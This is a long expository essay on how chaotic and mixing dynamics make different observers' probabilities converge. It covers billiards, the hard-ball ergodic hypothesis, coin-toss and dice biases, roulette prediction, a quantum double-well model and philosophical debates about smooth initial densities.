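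Werndl argues that chaos is the same thing as mixing. On this view, the distinctive consequence of chaos is that all sufficiently distant past events become nearly irrelevant to the probability of any given event. A more familiar criterion is that the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which tiny errors grow, is positive. For the doubling map, the exponent is the natural logarithm of 2 per step. Werndl points out that the average is over infinite time, and that some well-known chaotic attractors have regions where errors shrink for a while. Some mixing systems have no positive exponent, so observers can come to agree without exponential error growth.

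### Where the deleted digits go

The doubling map can flatten a density because it merges starting points. In an isolated mechanical system, by contrast, each state has exactly one past, and the motion preserves volume in phase space, the space whose points are complete states of the system. The density at a state is therefore always the initial density at the state it came from. Demers and Liverani (2026), in *Recent Progress in the Application of Transfer Operators to Dispersing Billiards*, write the evolution of a density in this form. A density that starts at 2 on half the space and zero elsewhere never flattens, because it will always be 2 on some half of the space and zero elsewhere.

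The baker's map shows how a system like this can still be mixing. It stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and stacks the right half on top of the left. The horizontal coordinate follows the doubling map, and each digit it loses becomes the first digit of the vertical coordinate, so no information disappears.

Suppose one observer spreads probability evenly over the left half of the square. After one step it fills the bottom half, after two steps it fills two horizontal strips, and after 20 steps it fills about half a million strips, each about a millionth of the square's height. Any region a thousandth of the square high then has a probability almost equal to its area. A second observer, who started with the right half, has all their probability in the gaps between the strips. The two now agree about every region of ordinary size, but the first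 is certain that the state lies in one of the strips and the second that it lies in a gap. The total difference between their densities is the same as it was at the start.

The agreement therefore holds for an outcome partition fixed in advance, but not for one that gets finer as the strips do. For the same reason, reversing the motion after 20 steps would bring the strips back together and restore the original disagreement.

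### Motion that loses volume

Friction and other losses of energy make volumes in phase space shrink. Edward Lorenz's 1963 equations, a simplified model of convection in a fluid, are the standard example:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = rx − y − xz, dz/dt = xy − bz

With Lorenz's values σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3, every volume shrinks exponentially at a rate of σ + 1 + b, or about 13.7, which reduces it by a factor of about 860,000 per unit of time. Paths approach an attractor, a set that draws in everything nearby, which in this case has zero volume. A probability density squeezed towards the attractor grows without limit, so it does not converge to another density.

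The paths do share a physical measure, a distribution on the attractor that gives the long-run fraction of time spent near each part of it, for all nearby starting points except a set of zero volume. The best-understood physical measures, called SRB measures after Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen, are smooth along the directions in which the motion stretches. Observers with absolutely continuous distributions give the exceptional starting points probability zero, so they all agree about the long-run fractions.

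As the dial example showed, people can agree about long-run fractions and still disagree about a particular late moment. Mixing on the attractor brings agreement about that moment too, because paths near the attractor behave almost exactly like paths on it. Werndl reports that mathematicians have proved that the motion is mixing, with a physical measure, for the Lorenz attractor and for Hénon maps, a family of simple maps of the plane.

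Sometimes a limiting density exists but is far from uniform. Werndl's *Determinism and Indeterminism* discusses a rule that Lorenz used to model daily temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees, in which a temperature m is followed by 4m(1 − m/30) the next day. Its invariant density is highest near the two ends, and temperatures within three degrees of 0 or 30 have a combined probability of 41%. If someone records only which of eight suitable bands the temperature falls in, the record has the same statistics as a random process in which each band leads to one of two bands with equal probability. A record of whether the temperature is above or below 15 degrees has the statistics of fair coin tosses.

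### Chaos without agreement, and agreement without chaos

Insensitivity does not require chaos. The stopping angle of Hopf's wheel is a smooth function of its initial speed, and nothing repeatedly stretches small differences, but a fast spin is still microconstant. The asteroids aren't chaotic either, or even ergodic, since each keeps its speed forever, yet their longitudes become uniform. A pendulum with friction is simpler still, because it is certain to come to rest at the bottom whatever the initial density.

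Observers of a chaotic system can also disagree permanently. A system may have several attractors, each with chaotic motion on it. If one observer gives a 30% probability to the starting points that lead to the first attractor and another gives them 90%, the later motion will not change either figure. But if the starting points that lead to different attractors alternate in fine bands, observers with smooth densities will give about the same probability to each attractor. The starting conditions that lead to different resting positions of a roulette wheel alternate in this way.

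A chaotic region can also consist of several pieces that the system visits in a fixed order. Werndl notes that numerical experiments suggest this for a few maps, and that people disagree about whether to call such motion chaotic. If there are two pieces, an observer who is 90% sure the system started in the first will be 90% sure it is there after any even number of steps.

Islands of regular motion have a similar effect. The standard map describes a rotor that receives a kick at regular intervals, with a strength that depends on its angle x:

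y_new = y + k sin 2πx, x_new = x + y_new

Here y represents the rotor's speed, and we keep only the fractional part of each variable. In simulations with large k, the points seem to scatter over the whole square. The physicist Boris Chirikov treated successive angles as independent and uniform to estimate how fast nearby points separate. But for decades no one could prove that the average rate was positive for even one value of k. Knill (1999) believed he had a proof in *The Problem of Positive Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy for the Standard map*, then removed the incorrect parts and listed the question as open.

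OpenAI recently proved that the rate is positive for all sufficiently large k, but gave no usable threshold. *Positivity of metric entropy of the standard map at large parameters* (Slijepčević, November 2026) showed that the rate stays within a fixed distance of log k once k exceeds exp(2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰). Chirikov's estimate is therefore right to leading order, and the correlations along real paths lower the rate by only a bounded amount. The threshold has more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ digits, so the theorem does not cover any value of k that people simulate.

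Even there, the map is not ergodic for every k. Slijepčević notes that a topologically typical set of large values of k gives islands of positive area, in which points circulate regularly and never leave. The probability an observer assigns to a point being on an island therefore never changes. The same proof shows that all the points with unusually slow separation, including those on islands, fill an area that shrinks at least as fast as 1/log k, so a smooth density would give them very little probability. But a positive average rate of separation does not establish that the remaining points form one mixing region.

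Conserved quantities are a more ordinary obstacle. If a system conserves energy, mixing can occur only among states with the same energy, so two observers who disagree about the energy at the start will always disagree about it. Energy is a candidate for a summary because the prior over it survives mixing.

### Billiards and hard balls

In mathematics, a billiard is a point that moves in straight lines and bounces off the walls of a table without losing speed. Whether its motion is regular or chaotic depends largely on the table's shape. On a circular table, the point meets the wall at the same angle every time, so the angle is a conserved quantity and the motion is regular. According to *What Do Bouncing Balls Tell Us About the Universe?* (2025), some other tables are chaotic, and on others the motion can be regular or chaotic depending on the starting point.

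In a Sinai billiard, a point moves among convex obstacles. Each obstacle acts like a convex mirror and spreads out a narrow beam of paths. The same model describes two colliding discs of radius r. They touch when their centres are 2r apart, so the position of one relative to the other moves like a point that bounces off a disc of radius 2r.

Sinai used this picture to prove the first case of a conjecture that goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases. *Further Developments of Sinai's Ideas* (2015) states the conjecture for two or more hard balls of equal mass on a flat torus, a box in which anything that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. The conjecture is that the system is ergodic once we fix its conserved quantities, which include energy and total momentum. *What mathematical billiards teach us about statistical physics?* (2020) explains that if the total momentum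 is not zero, a regular drift accompanies the ergodic motion. The balls must also be small enough, because large ones can divide the possible states into separate ergodic pieces.

More balls make the proof much harder. Each collision changes the paths of only two balls, so it spreads a beam of paths in only some directions. The proof must show that almost every path includes enough collisions to link all the balls. Simányi's *Proof of the Ergodic Hypothesis for Typical Hard Ball Systems* did this for almost every choice of masses and ball size. *The Boltzmann-Sinai Ergodic Hypothesis in Two Dimensions (Without Exceptional Models)* removed the exceptions for discs, and *Unconditional Proof of the Boltzmann-Sinai Ergodic Hypothesis* (2008) completed the argument for every number of balls by induction. In these systems, ergodicity implies the Bernoulli property, which is stronger than mixing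 and makes the motion equivalent, after relabelling, to a sequence of independent random trials.

So for this idealised gas, any two densities over the balls' positions and velocities that have the same conserved quantities eventually give the same probabilities for any fixed coarse outcome. The theorem does not apply to real atoms, which exert smooth forces on one another. *What mathematical billiards teach us about statistical physics?* cites a result of Markus and Meyer that non-ergodic systems are dense among smooth energy-conserving ones. An arbitrarily small change to the forces can therefore destroy ergodicity.

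Until October 2026, no one had proved ergodicity for a strictly convex table, whose walls curve outwards everywhere and focus beams instead of spreading them. *Strictly convex ergodic billiards* (Fan and Hasselblatt, 2026) proved ergodicity and the Bernoulli property for lemon billiards, tables shaped like the overlap of two discs. The proof requires one radius to be at least 300,000 times the other, so the table looks like a disc with a thin slice cut off along an almost straight line. On a full disc the bouncing angle never changes, but the cut is enough to make every smooth density lead to the same coarse statistics.

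### How long agreement takes

A proof of mixing gives a limit but no timetable. The most useful known rate is for a Sinai billiard in the plane whose obstacles do not overlap and leave no corridors, so that the time between collisions has an upper limit. Let g be the initial density and ψ any smooth quantity that an observer might measure. Demers and Liverani review a theorem that the average of ψ after time t differs from its long-run value by at most

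C × (roughness of g) × (roughness of ψ) × e^(−vt)

The constants C and v depend on the table. The roughness of g depends on its first and second derivatives, so this bound, like the one for the doubling map, is tighter for smoother densities. An observer whose density is a thousand times rougher must wait only about 6.9/v longer to get the same bound.

If the obstacles leave open corridors, agreement takes much longer. Some particles fly along a corridor for a very long time before hitting anything, and the fraction still in their first flight falls only as 1/t. Demers and Liverani report that the billiard also mixes at this rate. An observer would have to wait a thousand times longer to make the error a thousand times smaller. Some of the usual laws of statistics still hold, and *Statistical properties for irregular observables in slowly mixing hyperbolic systems* (2026) proves limit theorems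 for slowly mixing billiards.

Mixing can also depend on whether we count collisions or seconds. Suppose a system keeps returning to some surface in its phase space, always after a whole number of seconds. The sequence of return points may be mixing, but an observer who knows that the system started within a quarter of a second of a return will know at every later whole second that the time since the last return is within a quarter of a second of a whole number. Even when the return times have no common unit, mixing can be arbitrarily slow. Demers and Liverani cite an example by Ruelle with only two return times, in an irrational ratio. Proofs for billiards have to use the geometry of the motion to rule out such behaviour.

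Observers can agree even if no invariant distribution exists. If the obstacles move between collisions, the densities may have no fixed distribution to approach, but two densities can still approach each other, which Demers and Liverani call loss of memory. For irregular arrangements of obstacles, the existing proofs add artificial devices to ensure enough mixing, and the general case remains open.

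Demers and Liverani say there are essentially no results on such statistical properties for many interacting balls. The proof for hard balls does not establish whether the agreement takes one second or more than the age of the universe. Strevens's complaint about infinite speeds is therefore stronger for a gas than for a roulette wheel, for which the rate of convergence can be calculated.

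## Tests on coins, dice, roulette and quantum measurement

Coins, dice and roulette wheels, unlike a gas of many balls, are simple enough to model, film, and throw or spin thousands of times. Researchers can therefore check how close the results come to the theoretical probabilities at the speeds people use.

### Keller's strips

In 1986, the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed an idealised coin, which Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, describe. The coin has no thickness, starts heads up, turns end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. If it leaves the hand with upward speed u and lands at the same height, it spends a time 2u/g in the air, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a spin of ω radians per second, it turns through an angle of 2ωu/g. It lands heads if that angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number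 of turns, so the boundaries between heads and tails are

ω = (2n ± ½) πg/2u, for n = 0, 1, 2, …

These boundaries are hyperbolas on a chart of spin against upward speed. The strips between them are alternately heads and tails, and they get thinner as the toss gets more vigorous.

A coin that leaves the hand at 2.5 metres per second, spinning 20 times a second, stays in the air for about half a second and turns about ten times. At that upward speed, each strip of spin rates that produce the same face is about 1 revolution per second wide, or 5% of the spin. If the spin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 revolution per second, the probability of heads can't exceed 0.504, wherever the curve is centred. A tosser who reduced the standard deviation to 0.4 could raise the probability of heads to 0.78.

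Faster spins narrow the strips only along the axis of upward speed, so they even out the odds only if the upward speed varies too. At a fixed upward speed, the strips are equally wide at every spin, so adding a constant to all the spins would leave the odds as uneven as before, as with Hopf's wheel in oil. Keller proved that the coin becomes exactly fair only as both speeds go to infinity.

The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper. According to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), he found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way. The density over such a machine's launch conditions fits inside one strip, so it is not macroperiodic, and the strike ratio of one half gives no information about the next toss.

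### Why the starting side matters

Real coins wobble. In 2007, Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery analysed a thin coin that can rotate about any axis, and predicted that it would land slightly more often on the side that started facing up. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who later helped to test the prediction, found it counterintuitive, and asked in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started* why a wobble should matter after the first rotation, since a coin has no memory of how it started.

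The explanation is geometric, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) sets it out in steps. Imagine an arrow sticking out of the side that starts facing up. A second arrow represents the coin's angular momentum, whose direction stays fixed during free flight. The angle ψ between the two arrows also stays fixed, so the first arrow sweeps out a cone around the second. If ψ is 90°, the first arrow swings from straight up to straight down and back, and each side faces up for half the time. If ψ is smaller, the arrow still starts straight up but never points straight down, so it spends more than half its time above the horizontal. When it has gone through an angle θ around the cone, the height of its tip is

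cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ

The starting side faces up whenever this is positive, which means that cos θ is greater than −cot²ψ. If θ is equally likely to have any value at the moment of the catch, then for ψ between 45° and 135°,

P(same side) = ½ + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

| Angle ψ | Probability of landing on the starting side |
|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 |
| 85° | 0.502 |
| 80° | 0.510 |
| 60° | 0.608 |
| 45° | 1.000 |

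At 45° or less, the coin never turns over. Mahadevan and Yong point out that someone who learned to toss a coin this way, so that it only looked as if it was flipping, could win bet after bet.

The method of arbitrary functions still applies to spin and upward speed, since a vigorous toss spreads θ almost evenly around the cone for any reasonably smooth density over the two. But neither speed appears in the formula, so a harder toss can't remove the bias, as Diaconis also told Science News.

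ψ stays constant during the flight, and its effect on the result depends on which side started up. If ψ is 80°, an observer who is sure that the coin starts heads up gives heads a probability of 0.51, and one who is sure that it starts tails up gives heads 0.49. These probabilities differ however much the coin spins. A third observer, who considers the two starting sides equally likely at every value of ψ, gives heads a probability of exactly one half, whatever density they assign to ψ.

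### 350,757 tosses

Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery filmed 27 tosses with a high-speed camera, measured how much the coins wobbled, and estimated that people's tosses land on the starting side about 51% of the time. Most of the long series of tosses already on record could not test this estimate. Karl Pearson's 24,000 tosses and John Kerrich's 10,000, for example, had no record of the starting sides. In two series with known starting sides, Janet Larwood always started with heads and got 10,231 heads in 20,000 tosses, while Priscilla Ku always started with tails and got 10,014 tails in 20,000.

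Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, ran a much larger experiment. Forty-eight people tossed 44 kinds of coin in sequences of about 100 tosses, sometimes at "marathons" lasting up to 12 hours. Each person chose the first starting side at random, caught the coin in the hand, and started the next toss from the side that had just landed up. They repeated any toss in which they dropped the coin, and they filmed their sequences so that others could audit them.

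The coin landed on its starting side in 178,079 of 350,757 tosses, or 50.8%. That is about 2,700 more than half, or roughly nine standard deviations for independent fair tosses. Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.01%, with no sign that some kinds of coin favoured heads more than others. In the model, a same-side rate of 50.8% corresponds to a constant ψ of about 81°.

The bias varied from person to person, with individual rates ranging from 48.7% to 60.1%. The highest rate would require a ψ of about 61° on every toss. Without the four people whose rates exceeded 53%, the overall rate falls to 50.6%. The bias also shrank as people made more tosses. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the rate began at about 51.5% and that some 10,000 tosses might almost eliminate the bias. Perhaps people learn to toss with less wobble, although the researchers can't rule out tiredness or fading attention as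 the cause.

The participants also knew the hypothesis, and some might have influenced their results, though Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely. An informal replication by McGaw, in which 820 people each tossed a coin ten times, gave 50.9%. With only 8,200 tosses, this is less than two standard deviations from one half, so it would not be convincing alone.

Bartoš and colleagues calculate that, even with a bias this small, someone who knew the starting side could expect to win $19 from a thousand one-dollar bets at even odds. A casino would make about $27 from the same number of bets on a single-zero roulette wheel. The researchers recommend concealing the starting side when people use a coin toss to make an important decision.

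### The three-sided coin

A thick coin can also land on its edge. If every orientation in space is equally likely, it does so a third of the time when its thickness is 0.354 times its diameter, a figure the mathematician John von Neumann is said to have given on the spot. But a coin that turns end over end passes through only a circle of orientations, and its edge takes up a third of that circle when the thickness is 1/√3, or 0.577, times the diameter. Mahadevan and Yong confirmed the second figure by tossing thick coins.

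Two ways of treating the cases as equally probable give different answers, as with Bertrand's chords. The coin's motion determines which answer is correct, because it conserves angular momentum and never spreads the coin over all orientations.

### Dice that bounce only a few times

A die's starting position can affect the result, as a coin's can. Strzalko, Grabski and colleagues (2011), in *How Chaotic (or Random) Is the Dice Throw?*, modelled perfectly uniform dice that lose energy as they bounce. They found that a die is most likely to land on the face that was lowest at the start, so the most likely result for an ordinary cubic die is the number that started on top. The probabilities became equal only when the die had a lot of rotational energy and bounced many times, whereas a die thrown from a hand or a cup bounces only a few times.

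Marcin Kapitaniak and colleagues compared a similar model with film of real dice, shot at 1,500 frames per second. Inside Science's *Dice Rolls are Not Completely Random* (2012) reports that the starting number is slightly more likely to come up and that dice often kept the same face down after a bounce. Dice tumble more on a high-friction table. Kapitaniak said in the American Institute of Physics' *Predicting a die throw* (2012) that results are harder to predict on a table that makes the die bounce than on a soft surface.

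Strzalko and colleagues conclude that dice are not "fair by dynamics", but their definition is very demanding. It requires every neighbourhood of every initial condition, however small, to contain equal shares leading to each face. Keller's coin would fail at any finite speed, even when it is microconstant, because a small enough neighbourhood fits inside one strip. The dice's preference for the starting face is therefore a better reason to doubt the usual probabilities than their failure to meet this definition. Strzalko and colleagues give no figure for the size of that preference.

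A die can also be biased itself. Dimitriadis (2013), in *Windows of predictability in dice motion*, summarises an 1894 experiment in which the biologist W. F. Raphael Weldon reported 26,306 rolls of 12 dice. Fives and sixes made up 33.77% of the results, instead of the expected 33.33%. If the dice were slightly unbalanced, the excess reflects a change in the strike ratio, and observers with different smooth densities could all agree on the new figure. Knowing the starting face, by contrast, gives an advantage only to the observer who knows it.

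In 2009, Labby repeated Weldon's experiment with a machine. The results were close to those of fair dice, with no correlation between successive rolls. If the dice started each roll as they had landed on the previous one, the lack of correlation suggests that the machine shook them enough to remove any detectable effect of the starting face.

### Measuring a roulette ball

Casino roulette adds a ball, which the croupier launches around a fixed rim in the opposite direction to the wheel. Players may keep betting for some time after the launch, so they can measure the motion before betting. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, tested how much this helps.

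In their model, the ball slows at a constant rate and leaves the rim when its angular speed falls to √((g/r) tan α), where r is the radius of its path and α is the slope of the track. On a level table, this speed and the descent that follows are the same every time. A gambler can time successive laps of the ball and the wheel, then calculate when the ball will reach the metal deflectors below the rim and which pocket will be underneath. Small and Tse did not try to predict the bounces off the deflectors.

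A bet on a fair wheel with 37 pockets loses 2.7% on average. Using hand-timed laps, Small and Tse predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 trials. Betting on the 18 pockets in that half would have returned

(36/18) × (13/22) − 1 = +18%

This is weak evidence because there were so few trials. Small and Tse give a p-value below 0.15, but someone choosing 18 pockets blindly would have about a 22% chance of being right at least 13 times in 22. Small and Tse also predicted the exact pocket three times, which had only about a 2% chance of happening by luck.

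They then filmed 700 spins with a camera above the wheel. The ball landed in the predicted pocket significantly more often than expected by chance, and significantly less often in a pocket about a quarter of the wheel before it. The frequencies for most other pockets were consistent with chance. The camera results are better evidence that prediction is possible, but they suggest the advantage is small on a level wheel.

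A tilted table makes prediction much easier, because the ball tends to leave the rim on one side. The mathematician Edward Thorp found a large enough tilt, about 0.2 degrees, in roughly a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied. He estimated the expected return on such wheels at 15%, or 44% with a pocket-sized computer.

These predictions do not contradict Poincaré's result for red and black. Suppose the gap between the predicted and actual pockets follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 12 pockets, which would give roughly the success rate of the hand-timed trials. Betting on half the wheel can then be profitable. But the curve hardly changes between neighbouring pockets, which alternate between red and black except at the green zero, so the two colours remain almost equally likely. Betting on a colour only when the ball is unlikely to land on zero would raise the chance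 of winning from 0.486 to about 0.490 at best, still below the 0.5 needed to break even on an even-money bet.

### A particle with two wells

The quantum case is a calculation rather than an experiment. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition of two outcomes, with a number called an amplitude for each. If the amplitudes are α and β, the Born rule gives the first outcome a probability of |α|² and the second a probability of |β|². Between measurements, the state changes deterministically, according to the Schrödinger equation.

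Liam Bonds, Benjamin Feintzeig and colleagues apply the method of arbitrary functions to this problem in *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions*. They represent a measurement with two possible results as a particle in a landscape with two equal valleys, or wells, at x = a and x = −a. Its potential energy is

V(x) = ¼λ(x² − a²)²

where λ is a positive constant. The particle begins in a superposition with amplitude α for the right well and β for the left. A small disturbance from the environment, nicknamed the flea, makes the wells slightly unequal.

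Landsman and Reuvers had already argued that such a disturbance, which they call a "flea", could make a measurement produce one definite result. Van Heugten and Wolters objected that the probabilities would then depend only on where the flea was, not on α and β. Bonds, Feintzeig and colleagues reply by giving the flea an arbitrary probability density and showing that the Born probabilities still follow.

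The simplest version keeps only the two lowest energy levels. Let Δ be the difference between them without the flea, and let δ be the energy that the flea adds to the left well. The flea changes the difference to √(δ² + Δ²). Interference between the two levels oscillates at a rate equal to this new difference divided by the reduced Planck constant ħ. For a fixed δ, the oscillation never stops. But different values of δ give different rates, so under any density over δ the average interference fades with time, just as the average of sin(at + b) did for Poincaré's asteroids.

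The second step is to let ħ approach zero, which makes Δ shrink exponentially while δ stays the same. Suppose α and β are positive real numbers and |α|² is 0.7. Once the interference has averaged out, the probability of the right well is 0.743 for fleas with δ close to 10Δ, 0.705 at 100Δ and 0.7005 at 1,000Δ. As Δ shrinks, almost all the probability in any density over δ falls on values that give a result close to 0.7.

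But the model's derivation of the Born rule relies on the standard formula for quantum expectation values, which already squares the amplitudes. When δ is much larger than Δ, the flea hardly changes the weight of either well, so |α|² is nearly constant from the start and no single flea moves the whole state into one well. Averaging removes the interference, and the remaining weights are then interpreted as probabilities using the standard formula. The result is good evidence that the probabilities do not depend on the flea's density, but much weaker evidence about where they come from.

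The full double well needs stronger assumptions. The theorem allows only fleas for which the two lowest energy states approach the localised states faster than ħ approaches zero. Each flea must also be identifiable from its complete list of energy levels, and the distribution over those lists must be absolutely continuous. Time has to go to infinity before ħ goes to zero. Numerical work and approximations support the localisation, but Bonds, Feintzeig and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about its speed is strong and that they don't know whether other models of measurement share this feature. They have not extended the result to measurements with more than two outcomes, and they accept that they have derived some probabilities from others.

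### From gases to ecosystems

Strevens has applied microconstancy to much larger systems, including gases and ecosystems. In a population of rabbits and foxes, whether a particular rabbit survives the month depends on countless details of where the animals go, but ecologists can often predict the number of deaths from the sizes of the two populations. Strevens argues that the animals' movements scramble these details, much as a spin of the wheel does, so that each rabbit's probability of survival depends only on large-scale facts such as the number of foxes. If the rabbits' fates are also nearly independent, the individual differences average out and the population follows a simple law.

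This would explain why simple laws can hold for such complicated systems. The argument is plausible, but it is not a derivation like Keller's. Keller could calculate the strips because he had an equation for the coin, and nobody has a comparable equation for a fox. For gases, the proof for hard balls gives the argument some support, but it does not give a rate.

The coin experiment suggests a further difficulty, which is that starting conditions can have a lasting effect. A coin turns over many times in half a second but still lands slightly more often on the side it started on, because its tilt persists throughout the flight. Similarly, a rabbit that starts the month in a burrow next to a fox's den may keep that disadvantage all month, however unpredictably both animals move. Its chance of survival would then depend on where it started as well as on the number of foxes.

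## What the smoothness condition assumes

Observers come to agree only if their initial densities are smooth on the scale of the outcome bands. This condition rests on several assumptions, some easier to defend than others, even though it seems modest. Hardly anyone believes, for example, that croupiers favour the speeds that lead to red.

### An observer with biased digits

The condition assumes first that the observer's probability distribution has a density. The doubling map, which deletes the first binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 at each step, shows why this matters. An observer might treat the digits of the starting number as independent tosses of a coin that lands 0 with probability 0.7. This observer gives the left half of the interval from 0 to 1, where the first digit is 0, a probability of 0.7. After each step, the remaining digits are still independent tosses of the same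 coin, so the observer's distribution does not change. The left half still has probability 0.7 after a million steps, whereas for every observer with a density its probability approaches one half.

This distribution gives some probability to every interval and none to any single number, but it has no density. Under any density, half of a number's binary digits are 0s in the long run, with probability one. The observer who believes the digits are biased is just as certain that 70% of them are 0s, and so puts all their probability on a set of numbers with zero total length.

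We can see the problem by magnifying the line. Divide it into 2ⁿ equal cells, one for each string of n digits. If k of the digits are 0s, the average density in the cell is

1.4ᵏ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 are independent, and each is 1 with probability 0.7. If we divide the interval into cells according to the first 20 digits, the average density in a cell ranges from 0.00004 to 837. Two neighbouring cells that differ only in their last digit have probabilities in the ratio 7 to 3, however narrow they are, so this distribution never looks flatter under magnification, unlike a continuous density.

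We can't use the proof of mixing to decide who is right, because doubling also leaves the biased-digit distribution unchanged and is mixing relative to it. A second observer might share the first one's view of the coin but learn that the first five digits are all 1s. From the fifth step onwards, this observer also gives the left half a probability of 0.7. Everyone whose distribution has a density relative to the biased-digit one ends up at 0.7, and everyone with an ordinary density ends up at 0.5, so mixing produces agreement within each group but not between them.

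The best reply is that a tiny error removes the bias. Suppose the true starting number is the biased-digit number plus an independent error, spread evenly over an interval 1/2²⁰ wide, about a millionth. Twenty doublings stretch the error over the whole line, which makes the distribution exactly uniform. An observer who expects the bias to last forever must therefore be certain that no such error has disturbed even the thousandth digit. This would be an odd belief about a speed or a length, because no known process sets the digits of a speed one at a time, but it would be reasonable about a number that someone had written down by tossing a biased coin for each digit.

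A distribution over the numbers a computer can store has no density either. If a program stores 53 binary digits after the point, repeated doubling modulo 1 takes every number it can represent to exactly 0 within 53 steps, after which all observers agree on a probability other than one half.

Requiring a density therefore excludes some reasonable beliefs about unusual cases, but it is too weak to ensure agreement over any finite time. An observer who expects the first thousand digits to be biased and the rest to be fair has a density. Their probability for the left half is still 0.7 after 999 steps and drops to one half after step 1,000. During those 999 steps, their predictions are the same as those of the observer with no density. Over realistic times, agreement depends on a limit on how steep the density can be.

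### A variable almost identical to speed

Whether a density is steep depends on the variable. Take the wheel with 36 arcs again, spinning at about 1 revolution per second, where a red band and a black band together cover 0.0056 revolutions per second. Let v be the speed, and define a new variable

u = v + ε sin(kv)

We choose k so that the sine completes one cycle for each pair of bands, with cos(kv) equal to 1 at the centre of every red band. As long as εk is less than 1, u rises whenever v does, so each speed has its own value of u. A flat density in u corresponds to a density in v proportional to 1 + εk cos(kv), which has a crest on every red band. Averaging over the bands gives

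P(red) = ½ + εk/π

| Variable in which the density is flat | Largest difference from v (revolutions per second) | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.50 |
| u, with εk = 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| u, with εk = 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.69 |
| u, with εk = 0.9 | 0.0008 | 0.79 |

Even in the last row, u and v differ by less than a third of a band, and no ordinary speedometer could tell them apart. If we measure initial conditions by u, the wheel is still microconstant, but the strike ratio for red is 0.79.

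Rosenthal stresses the contrast with Bertrand's chords, where two ordinary ways of choosing a chord give different answers. Replacing a wheel's speed with its kinetic energy, which depends on the square of the speed, makes almost no difference. A density that is flat in energy keeps the probability of red within 0.001 of one half. Changing the answer appreciably requires a periodic distortion tuned to the bands, and the resulting quantity appears in no physical theory.

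Rosenthal argues that the preference for v is more than a habit. He says that the pattern of bands helps to explain why the wheel's results look random, and that this explanation would be worthless if u were as good a variable as v. Adapting a remark by the philosopher David Lewis, he adds that if we couldn't tell natural kinds from contrived ones, we would have worse problems than puzzles about chance.

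Gallow makes a similar reply in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*. The method needs a correct equation relating causes to outcomes, and philosophers generally think that only natural variables can appear in such equations. Gallow holds that explaining what makes a variable natural comes before any theory of chance. But converting u back into v and applying the usual formula gives an equation in u that always predicts correctly where the wheel stops. Predictive accuracy therefore doesn't exclude u, and the reply depends entirely on naturalness.

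A more practical reason to prefer v is that u suits only one wheel. On a wheel with 34 arcs, the bands have a different width, and a flat density in u gives red a probability of about one half over any range of speeds that covers a full extra turn. Repainting the wheel or oiling its bearings would require a new u but not a new v. Someone who forms a view about hand speeds before seeing the wheel can't know which spacing of ripples would favour red.

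Strevens instead accepts that both microconstancy and macroperiodicity are relative to a way of measuring initial conditions, and requires a single measure on which both hold. If people's actual spins are spread evenly in v, their density in u is 19 times as high at the centre of a black band as at the centre of a red one. Measured by u, the spins are not macroperiodic, so the strike ratio of 0.79 doesn't count. The actual spins thus rule out u. For spins that might have happened but didn't, Strevens uses the standard measures of time, distance and other physical quantities. An observer who has no information about actual spins can rely only on these standard measures.

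Physicists have another defence for systems such as gases. They measure regions of phase space by their volume in positions and momenta, and the motion preserves this volume. Rosenthal also reports the argument that this volume naturally extends counting to continuous quantities. He grants that neither feature obviously bears on how often real systems start in a given region. The biased digits show that preservation alone is not enough, since doubling preserves their distribution too.

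### Where smooth inputs come from

Even if speed is the right variable, something must have made the distribution of speeds smooth. If an earlier process did, that process presumably had smooth inputs too, and the same question arises about them. Philosophers call this the input problem. In Strevens's words, a probability distribution over spin speeds leaves the problem "merely pushed one step back along the causal chain".

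*Reviving Frequentism* objects to range accounts, which identify probabilities with proportions of initial conditions, on the ground that the method explains probabilities by probabilities. The paper adds that a full density contains much more information than anyone needs to get the outcome frequencies.

Inputs are not always smooth, and Rosenthal gives the example of a carnival wheel. Pins on its rim mark the borders between segments, and a fixed pointer knocks against them as the wheel turns. If the black segments are twice as wide as the red ones, red fills a third of the rim but comes up considerably more than a third of the time, because the pins do most of the braking.

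Suppose friction removes one unit of energy while a red segment passes the pointer and two units while a black one passes, and each pin removes four units. The wheel then stops in a red segment if it enters with less than five units, and in a black one if it enters with less than six. The bands of initial energy that lead to red and black therefore have widths in the ratio 5 to 6, so any smooth density over initial speeds gives red a probability of about 5/11, or 0.45. The stopping positions are two thirds denser in the red segments than in the black ones. Starting from a smooth density over stopping positions would wrongly give red a probability of one third.

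Von Kries's solution was to go back to the earlier state, here the speed of the wheel. He called a set of ranges original if going back still further would not change the proportions. If a striped distribution turned up with no mechanism behind it, he would regard it as a coincidence that should not guide anyone's expectations. Rosenthal is sympathetic but notes that the search for original ranges leads back to the beginning of the universe, which von Kries did not consider.

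Applying the smoothness condition to earlier initial conditions does not always improve the answer. Gallow describes a slot machine that starts from a seed between 0 and 1. At each pull it multiplies its current number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps only the fractional part. It pays out if the result lies between 0.222 and 0.223. With suitable constants, a smooth density over seeds gives a payout on the 300th pull a probability of about 1/1000. But the owners had picked six candidate seeds at random and rolled a die to choose among them, and exactly one of the six leads to a payout on that pull. A smooth density over the die's initial conditions therefore gives a probability of 1/6. Going back further, to include how the six candidates were picked, gives about 1/1000 again.

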